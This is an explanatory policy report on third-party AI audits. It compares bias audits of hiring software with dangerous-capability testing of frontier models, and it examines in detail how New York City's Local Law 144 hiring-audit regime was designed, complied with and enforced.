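# Third-party AI audits: can bias audits and dangerous-capability testing share the same rules and institutions?

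## Two kinds of AI audit and what both depend on

In an AI audit, an independent party examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated standard or claim. Lawmakers and companies now ask for two kinds. One tests whether automated decisions, such as who gets a job interview, treat groups of people differently. The other tests whether the most capable general-purpose models could help someone cause mass harm, for instance by building a biological weapon. Different people developed the two kinds of audit, yet proposals for both call for much the same arrangements, such as approved auditors, rights of access and legal protection for testers. Governments now have to decide whether to set up one system for both or a separate system for each.

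Researchers on the two sides define "audit" in similar ways, and under both definitions the auditor needs a standard to judge against. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of what AI oversight can learn from audits in other industries, treats an audit as a comparison between how a product behaves and clearly stated expectations, standards or claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models, describes a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims.

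Independence is harder to define. By convention, a first-party audit is a company's check of its own products, a second-party audit is a customer's check of a supplier, and a third-party audit is an outsider's check. Raji and colleagues warn that the outsider can be independent in name only. If the company chooses and pays the auditor and controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and the result has few consequences, the audit may work no differently from a first-party audit.

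### Three meanings of the word

A bias audit measures a tool's outcomes by group. Suppose a retailer uses software to screen job applicants, and it passes 60 of every 100 men but only 45 of every 100 women. The auditor divides the women's rate by the men's and gets 0.75. Someone then has to decide whether that is acceptable. New York City's hiring-audit law is based on this kind of calculation. The auditor doesn't need to know how the software works, but does need data on people, including their sex or race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica ran a more elaborate comparison on COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditors, cites a 77 per cent gap in predicted risk between Black and white people, after controls for prior crimes, age,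 gender and actual reoffending.

In a dangerous-capability test, the tester tries to get a general-purpose model, often before its release, to do something harmful, such as carrying out a complex cyberattack. Unlike a bias audit, the test involves no applicants or groups. In the version that Brundage and colleagues consider achievable now, an outside team runs its own private test questions on several versions of the model and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Switching them off matters because a model that refuses to help may still be able to. The tester can also miss a capability by asking badly, so finding nothing doesn't prove the model lacks it. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), a position paper from the company that makes the Claude models, proposed two stages for this reason: a fast automated screen tuned to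 miss as little as possible, then expert probing wherever the screen raises a concern. Strictly speaking, such a test is an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit once somebody compares the result with a standard or with the developer's claims.

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law required or what its own procedures promised. The auditor reads records and interviews staff, but may never test the model. An early draft of SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check them against their own safety protocols. Legislators dropped that requirement, though a bill on frontier developers that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 contains a similar one. AB 1018, another California bill, would apply the same kind of check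 to companies whose software makes or shapes consequential decisions about people. Because compliance audits appear in proposals on both bias and dangerous capabilities, shared rules are easiest to imagine for them. But a company that promised little can pass a compliance audit while selling a biased tool or a dangerous model.

Writers often switch between these meanings. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), summarising earlier work, observed that computer scientists mostly mean tests of a system's inputs and outputs, while other people mean a broader check against norms and regulations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines auditing, in algorithmic decision-making, as the experimental investigation of potential discrimination. That definition differs so much from Brundage and colleagues' account that a legislator who read both could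 reasonably think they described different professions.

### Where the two traditions came from

Discrimination testing is the older of the two. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how the method spread. Some researchers hired testers to pose as people seeking a job, a mortgage or a car. Others mailed employers pairs of résumés that listed equivalent education and experience and differed in little but the applicant's name, such as "Emily" or "Lakisha", so a gap in the replies pointed to race. Researchers kept the designs simple so that judges and lawyers could follow them, and they told nobody in advance because a landlord who knew about the test would avoid discriminating.

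Sandvig and colleagues proposed five ways to apply this method to internet platforms. Researchers could read the platform's code, survey its users, send it automated queries, run programs that pose as users, or recruit real people to act as testers. They doubted that reading code would reveal much, because whether a ranking system discriminates depends on its data as much as on its instructions, and programmers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate. Researchers who used automated queries or fake accounts risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. That left recruiting real people as the most promising design. Housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, but an audit of a dominant search engine targets one company, so Sandvig and colleagues expected organised corporate opposition, especially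 from companies that were at fault.

The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared how accurately commercial software classified faces by gender across demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested facial recognition products for years without measuring demographic differences. It became known only after *Gender Shades* that those products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. By the convention Raji and colleagues describe, work by academics, journalists and nonprofits does not usually count as an audit, even though these groups found many of the problems that made lawmakers want audits.

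Outside testing of frontier models began in earnest in 2023, when OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examine GPT-4 before its release. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* says the same nonprofit also evaluated Anthropic's systems. In a submission to the US government that June, Anthropic (2023) asked for mandatory external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its flaws before release. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have since tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems these institutes found.

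These testers need an invitation from the developer. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that participation was voluntary, that confidential contracts usually set the terms, and that most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and see outputs. Assessments were done once, though companies kept changing the systems afterward. Evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, so those who published unwelcome findings had reason to worry about being invited back. A researcher testing for bias with two matched résumés did not have this worry, but also saw nothing confidential.

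### A quarrel, and a possible truce

People who work on present harms and people who worry about catastrophe have often been at odds. Many who study discrimination find talk of catastrophe speculative, and convenient for the companies because it draws attention away from people whom automated systems already turn down for jobs and homes. The usual reply is that society can correct a biased hiring tool after the fact but may not get that chance with an engineered pandemic. Both groups also compete for the attention of the same legislators and, to some extent, for the same funding. Their lists of concerns barely overlap. Raji and colleagues write about tenant screening, child welfare, hiring and criminal justice. Brundage and colleagues sort their risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and discrimination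 is not among the headings.

Audits look like common ground for people worried about bias and people worried about dangerous capabilities, because both think companies should not audit themselves and neither has to concede which harm is worse. Supporters of SB 813, a California bill to set standards for auditors of AI systems and models in general, included Eticas, an algorithmic-auditing organisation, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) argues that without shared and open foundations, auditors cannot learn from one another's work and regulators cannot judge whether audits are consistent. But support for the same bill is weak evidence that the two organisations agree on what auditors should look for.

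### What an audit regime has to settle

Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes, including those for company accounts, organic labels, children's products and nursing homes. The people who design such schemes face the same few decisions, whatever is being audited.

They have to define who may audit, in terms of both competence and independence. Competence can't be taken for granted. In one study the authors cite, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent. A government can register auditors on a public list, or rely on accreditation, in which some body certifies that they are competent and independent.

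Audits also depend on what auditors are allowed to see. Every third-party scheme in the comparison gave auditors some privileged access to information, and Raji and colleagues regard the lack of such access as the most serious weakness of AI auditing. Companies can give access while keeping their models protected, as they do when the US standards institute tests facial recognition software through a custom interface. But for some questions the auditor may need white-box access, the ability to examine or alter a model's internals.

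The designers must also decide how to protect auditors. New York University researchers studying how Facebook delivers advertisements faced a cease-and-desist order, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could define the limited conditions under which an auditor is liable, and that an auditor who sells a company's secrets to a competitor could lose the credential.

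The last decision is what the audit covers, and the two literatures disagree about it. Raji and colleagues want narrow questions tied to existing law. For example, an auditor would ask whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. They point to corporate audits of environmental and social responsibility, which cover so much so vaguely that the certificates risk becoming "cheap talk". Brundage and colleagues worry that an audit can be too narrow. An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company, because the riskier system may be an internal one that the audit left out, so they want audits to consider the whole organisation. It seems possible to combine the two approaches by asking precise questions across a whole company, though such an audit would be expensive.

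Someone also has to act on an audit's findings. Raji and colleagues treat disclosure and follow-up as a separate design question.

### One set of institutions or two

One hope is that work on one kind of audit will also help with the other. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a testing regime for current systems helps to manage their problems while "providing infrastructure we can use for the systems of the future". It cited election integrity, harmful discrimination and national-security misuse together as reasons for outside oversight. But the regime would cover only a narrow set of the largest systems, which presumably excludes most software that screens job applicants. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing in June 2026, he did not include discrimination among the four areas he named: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems,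 and automated research that could speed up the other three.

Raji and colleagues argue that "the turn toward audits alone is unlikely to achieve actual algorithmic accountability", and that the institutions around the auditor determine whether an audit is worth anything. They propose a national incident reporting system, a board to oversee auditors, accreditation and a register of results. They wrote about harms from deployed algorithms and did not claim that the same board could oversee tests for bioweapons knowledge. Brundage and colleagues come closest to that claim. They say that independence and careful handling of sensitive information would matter whatever risks an audit covered, so a reader could accept their design but prefer a different scope.

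The opposing view is that the two tasks differ too much to share institutions. An auditor of hiring software needs statistics and employment law, whereas a capability tester may need to know virology or how to break into a network. A bias audit is more useful when people can read it, but developers already withhold details of how their models might assist a chemical or biological attack, and Anthropic notes that some national-security testing involves classified matters that only certain governments can evaluate. A test of a general-purpose model also cannot establish how one employer's use of it treats applicants. In the debate over SB 813, the California Chamber of Commerce came close to this view. It told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to judge standards and audit methods across health care, finance,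 cybersecurity and every other field. The Chamber represents companies that would face the audits, so it has its own reasons to object, but its point about expertise is valid regardless.

That point is a strong argument against a single set of tests but a weaker one against a common rule on conflicts of interest. In the comparison of thirteen schemes, the laboratories that test children's products and the firms that audit company accounts are both accredited, and in both cases the audited company chooses and pays them. However, different regulators run those two schemes, so the resemblance supports copying a design more than merging the agencies. The US Food and Drug Administration is a partial counterexample because it handles two different jobs under different rules, relying on accredited private auditors for medical devices and public inspectors for clinical trials.

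## How New York City's hiring audit works

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit must test for disparate impact, which means an unequal effect on different groups, regardless of intent. After two rounds of draft rules, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set the formula that auditors must use, and it has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

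### Which tools count, and what employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output about a person, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview. It doesn't cover spreadsheets or programs that transcribe video interviews. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The rules define this narrowly: the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. An employer that gives a score the same weight as an interview, and never uses the score to overrule other conclusions, therefore doesn't need an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that two employers could use identical software and only one would fall under the law. Each employer decides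 for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

The audit requirement covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, so software that only picks people to interview needs an audit. Software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply does not need one, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The job must generally be tied to an office in the city, though a remote job can qualify.

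The employer or employment agency must have the tool audited, even though most employers lease their software from a vendor. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, and several employers may then rely on that audit. Before using the tool, each employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, with the number of applicants in each group, their results and the source of the data. It must leave the summary up for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The city keeps no central register, so anyone who wants to compare employers has to visit each employer's website.

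Employers must tell applicants who live in the city that they will use such a tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess, at least ten business days in advance. A general statement on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the rules don't require the employer to offer one.

An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year. DCWP takes complaints about missing audits and notices. It refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

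### The calculation

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software advances 120 of the men and 66 of the women. The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance, which is 30 per cent for men and 22 per cent for women. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest rate to get the group's impact ratio, which is 1.00 for men and 0.73 (22 divided by 30) for women.

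Some tools score every applicant and leave the employer to decide how many to interview. The rules assess these tools by scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 220 of the 400 men and 130 of the 300 women score above the median, their scoring rates are 55 and 43 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.79. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the ratio among those interviewed might be very different.

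The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined figures can show a gap that doesn't appear in the separate ones. The city illustrates this with a tool that scores people for "culture fit". Women overall have a ratio of 0.82, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, because only 3 of the 12 scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. These groups are so small that a few different scores would change the ratios substantially.

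### The four-fifths rule, and the missing pass mark

In US employment law, if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's, officials conventionally treat the gap as a sign of possible disparate impact that should be investigated. This four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. In the worked example, the women's ratio of 0.73 is below the threshold. The software would have had to advance 72 women, six more than it did, to reach 0.80.

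The rule is crude because it ignores the number of applicants. If the software in the example treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap this wide among 700 applicants only about 2 per cent of the time. The same ratio among 70 applicants would be weak evidence that the software treated men and women differently. New York allows auditors to report this kind of calculation but doesn't require it.

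The city's law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.73, or 0.33, and keep using the tool, and DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. The idea was that job seekers would avoid employers with bad figures, and that employers and vendors would improve their tools to avoid embarrassment. One argument for this approach is that a fixed threshold might have encouraged vendors to adjust their software only until it reached 0.80. But because the audit doesn't compare the tool with any standard, it is closer to a measurement than an audit under the stricter definitions.

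A bad audit result can still expose an employer to claims under other laws. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a December 2025 change to New York State's human rights law that expressly allows claims based on disparate impact. An employer facing such a claim may have to prove that its tool is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory practice would do. An employer that publishes an honest audit therefore gives potential plaintiffs some of their evidence. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered employers protection for audits done under a local law, which gives employers a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover their software.

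The federal government is abandoning the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The government's personnel agency, OPM (2026), cited that opinion when it removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. On 16 October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a final rule that would rescind the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines, as reported in National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). According to the same article, rescinding the guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact, because that liability comes from Title VII itself.

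Another federal change could affect the city's audit more directly. Local Law 144 defines its race and sex categories as the ones employers must report on the EEO-1, an annual federal form about their workforce. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the form. *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that the agency sent a final version for White House review on 9 November but had not published it by early December. If the form is abolished, the city's law, read literally, will refer to categories that nobody has to report. A court might well apply the categories that were in force when the council passed the law, but the council could remove the doubt by listing them in the law itself.

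### Whose data the auditor uses

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use. These can come from one employer or several, but an employer can rely on other companies' records only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. Auditors who worked on the first audits noted in a 2023 article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the rules set no minimum contribution, so almost any amount would seem to qualify. The pooled records can also cover different types of job, which can hide a real gap or create a false one. If the software treats men and women alike in every job, but more women apply for the jobs with few openings, the pooled figures will show a gap that doesn't exist in any single job.

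The rules also don't specify what period or region the audit data must come from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report that the mix of applicants in some published audits suggests the data didn't come from New York. They work for Eticas, which sells auditing software, and they want the city to require local data from the past 12 months.

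If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, the employer can rely on test data, which the rules define as any data that isn't historical. This option is open to an employer using a tool for the first time or one with only six months of sparse records, but not to one with three years of ample records. The summary has to explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from, but DCWP has set no standard for its quality and no threshold for statistical significance. DCWP also points employers to test data if they don't collect demographic information from applicants, so a company that never asks about race or sex can meet the requirement without anyone measuring how its own applicants fared.

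An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the summary must justify the omission and still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In one of the city's sample tables, the only ratio below 0.80 is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. An auditor could omit this ratio because they make up well under 2 per cent of the 2,571 applicants. But selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

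Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish this exception because it lets auditors drop the groups that may be most vulnerable. They note that Native Americans and Pacific Islanders each make up far less than 2 per cent of the city's population. People of two or more races exceed 2 per cent but fall below it once the auditor splits them by sex. The complaint is fair, but a ratio based on 17 people gives readers very little information, and they can still calculate it from the published rates. Pooling records over several years would probably help these groups more than publishing unstable ratios.

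Missing answers can distort the result more than either of these problems. Applicants often don't have to state their sex or race, and DCWP forbids auditors to guess it or infer it with software. The auditor leaves applicants who didn't answer out of the calculation and reports how many there were. According to the auditors writing for IAPP, employers are more likely to have the information for people they interviewed or hired, so people the tool rated poorly are more likely to be missing. The table shows how the worked example could change if every successful applicant stated their sex but some unsuccessful ones did not.

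| Unsuccessful applicants who don't state their sex | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 of 400 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 0.73 |
| Half the men, half the women | 120 of 260 (46%) | 66 of 183 (36%) | 0.78 |
| Half the men, two-thirds of the women | 120 of 260 (46%) | 66 of 144 (46%) | 0.99 |

The software made the same decisions in all three cases. In the third, the summary would report 296 people of unknown sex, which should worry a careful reader, who still couldn't work out the true ratio.

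### Who may do the audit

The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement. Anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool is ineligible, as is anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that Raji and colleagues warned can make an outsider independent in name only.

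The law doesn't require auditors to have a qualification or licence, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. One member of the public, commenting on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, argued that the city should regulate auditors too, but the final rules include no such regulation. Anyone with a spreadsheet can do the arithmetic, but preparing the data takes judgement. The auditors writing for IAPP had to decide, for example, how to count a candidate who had applied for dozens of jobs at the same company, and how to handle a tool that sorts people into several classes without giving a score. Two competent auditors could make different choices and publish different ratios for the same tool.

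The law also gives the auditor no right of access. Vendors have no duty to cooperate, and some are reluctant because they fear liability or don't want to spend the time. Sometimes the vendor holds the scores while only the employer knows the applicants' race and sex, so the auditor needs records from both. The auditor can do the calculation from these records without running the software, so the audit requires even less than black-box access. This keeps the audit cheap, but the auditor can't confirm that the records are complete or that they came from the tool being audited. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully examine a small random sample of audited systems to deter false reporting.

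### What the audit leaves out

The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity. They omit age and disability, although other laws forbid discrimination on both grounds. Software that automatically rejects older applicants could therefore have perfect ratios in New York's audit. *Null Compliance* identifies the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, as a case about such software.

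The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool predicts job performance. With enough applicants, a program that picked names at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00 but be useless to the employer. A tool with a ratio of 0.73 might be measuring a skill the job needs or penalising women for something irrelevant, and the ratio doesn't show which. The federal guidelines address this by setting out how employers can show that a test is job-related. New York adopted the guidelines' comparison of selection rates but not this part.

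Finally, the calculation covers only the tool's output, not the whole hiring process. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that in their audits, technical choices made before the software runs and human decisions made afterward significantly affected the outcome. If managers reject most of the women whom the software recommends, the published ratio stays the same.

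## What New York City's law produced

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

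The true numbers may be somewhat higher. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants, and they had trouble finding documents that did exist. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and employers may use software differently when hiring for other work.

Even so, the researchers didn't accuse the other 373 employers of breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a report that it paid for. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a condition the researchers called "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but couldn't calculate the compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

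Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to check the findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Another employer had posted an audit on its website with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't the kind that needed an audit.

### Who decided what the law meant

Employers could exempt themselves because the law left so much to their judgement. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, and on the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups, which included some of the researchers, often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted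 to keep the test, and it stayed. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. One auditor said that many clients first had to be convinced the audit was a good use of their money.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some did the calculation and wrote the report. Others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. One said that working closely with clients on their data improved the audit, while others thought that an auditor who gives advice is no longer independent. Two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the same client.

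Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, arguing that it was independent. The final rules clearly state that no one who works for the employer can be the independent auditor, so a company that did this after April 2023 was ignoring the definition.

Many of the interviewees sell audits or related advice, and some auditors who had published reports declined to take part. The interviews are good evidence that these practices existed, but they can't show how common they were.

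### Data that auditors couldn't get

The law places no duty on vendors, and auditors often had to persuade them to hand over data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting data was among the biggest obstacles and that the team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Two others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. Some clients released a little data at first and gave full access only after the early results showed a problem.

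Even a cooperative client might not have the right records. Some employers concluded that their software couldn't be biased because they had never collected data on race or sex. Auditors said that inferring race or sex from applicants' names was still common, although the rules forbid it. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because half the US population is. An auditor said the city gave so little guidance on choosing data that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

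### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since a single report can cover several tools or types of job. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

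Fifty-three per cent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

*Null Compliance* found that only 9 of the 386 ratios it collected were below 0.8. That share is much lower than Gerchick and colleagues' 53 per cent, but theirs is a share of audits, and an audit counts towards it if even one of its many ratios is low. The *Null Compliance* ratios came from 13 distinct reports, and if the nine low ones had been scattered at random, about half of the reports would have contained at least one.

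The published audits may still show better results than the unpublished ones. According to *Null Compliance*, auditors in the interview study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool. Some employers probably withheld bad results, but how often is unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues' collection shows that many employers published unflattering figures.

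Many of the figures were also unreliable. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 per cent used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell what the rest used. One auditor generated applicants' scores randomly, and another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither audit could show how the tool treats real applicants.

Pooled historical data could also obscure an individual employer's results. The researchers found many identical results in reports from several employers that used the same vendor's tools. They couldn't establish why, and the rules allow employers to pool their records. But readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report, or whether that employer's own applicants had fared better or worse than the pool.

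Missing demographic data was the most common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To calculate how much this could change each ratio, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. They then worked out the group's selection rate if the software had rejected all of them and if it had selected all of them.

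In the earlier example, the software advanced 120 of 260 men and 66 of 144 women, and 296 further applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.99. If those 296 were all women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 66 out of 440, or 15 per cent, and the ratio would fall to about 0.3. If they were all women and the software advanced them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.8.

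By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Both figures show what share of the published ratios could be below 0.8 given what the audits left out, not what share of tools fail the four-fifths rule.

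The city's formula should never produce an impact ratio above 1, but 54 per cent of the audits reported at least one. Auditors had differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. In 86 per cent of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. The law also bars employers from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool or published a new report that the researchers missed.

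### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 report called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

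Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists compiled at Cornell and the ACLU. These companies had all published an audit, so the review left out employers that had published nothing. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and the way companies posted the results. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied technical expertise. The Comptroller's 17 findings remain unproven, and DCWP declined to investigate them fully.

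DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and the complaint system didn't work. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75 per cent of them never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt, an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The city recorded few of the test calls as complaints about hiring software, and its website didn't explain how to make one. Better call handling would have helped only people who knew they had something to report, and an employer that ignores the law may never tell applicants that it uses the software.

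DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it dependent on complaints. The first claim carries little weight, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of the calls would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

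The sources disagree about how much more DCWP could have done. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively or demand documents. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it. Even if *Null Compliance* is right, the agency could have checked published reports against the rules, as the Comptroller's staff did.

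### Enforcement in 2026

New leadership may change this. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from late November, reports that DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and better technical capabilities under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner early in the year and has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The firm sells such advice, as do DLA Piper and DCI Consulting Group, where Timko and Schmidt work, so their warnings of tougher enforcement are also good for business, but DCWP does have a larger budget and a new commissioner.

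Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) mentions a policy statement on AI enforcement by three city agencies. It also describes the POWER Act, a bill Mamdani announced in October. The bill would let individuals, workers and small businesses sue over unfair, deceptive or otherwise unlawful practices, and let nonprofits bring claims on behalf of the public. Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue. If the bill passes, and if courts treat a missing audit as an unlawful practice, applicants may no longer have to rely on DCWP. They would still have to find out that an employer used a tool Local Law 144 covers.

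The New York City Council's Local Law 25, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), also orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees.

### Why the law underperformed

If DCWP had enforced the existing law perfectly, it would have caught the in-house auditors, the invented gender figures, the impossible ratios and the missing dates. Fixing these failures didn't require a new law, though Groves and colleagues' interviewees doubted that the agency was equipped to enforce the existing one.

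An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview is lawfully exempt, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't have reached it. This is a drafting fault, probably the most damaging one, because it limits how many audits exist for anyone to check. *Null Compliance* proposes that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. DCWP wrote the narrow definition of "substantially assist", so it could presumably widen that definition without the council, though the phrase itself is in the law.

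The council also did not create a central register or give auditors a right to vendors' data. It could easily have required a register. Binding vendors was harder because a city has little authority over software companies based elsewhere. A state or national legislature would have less excuse for not binding them.

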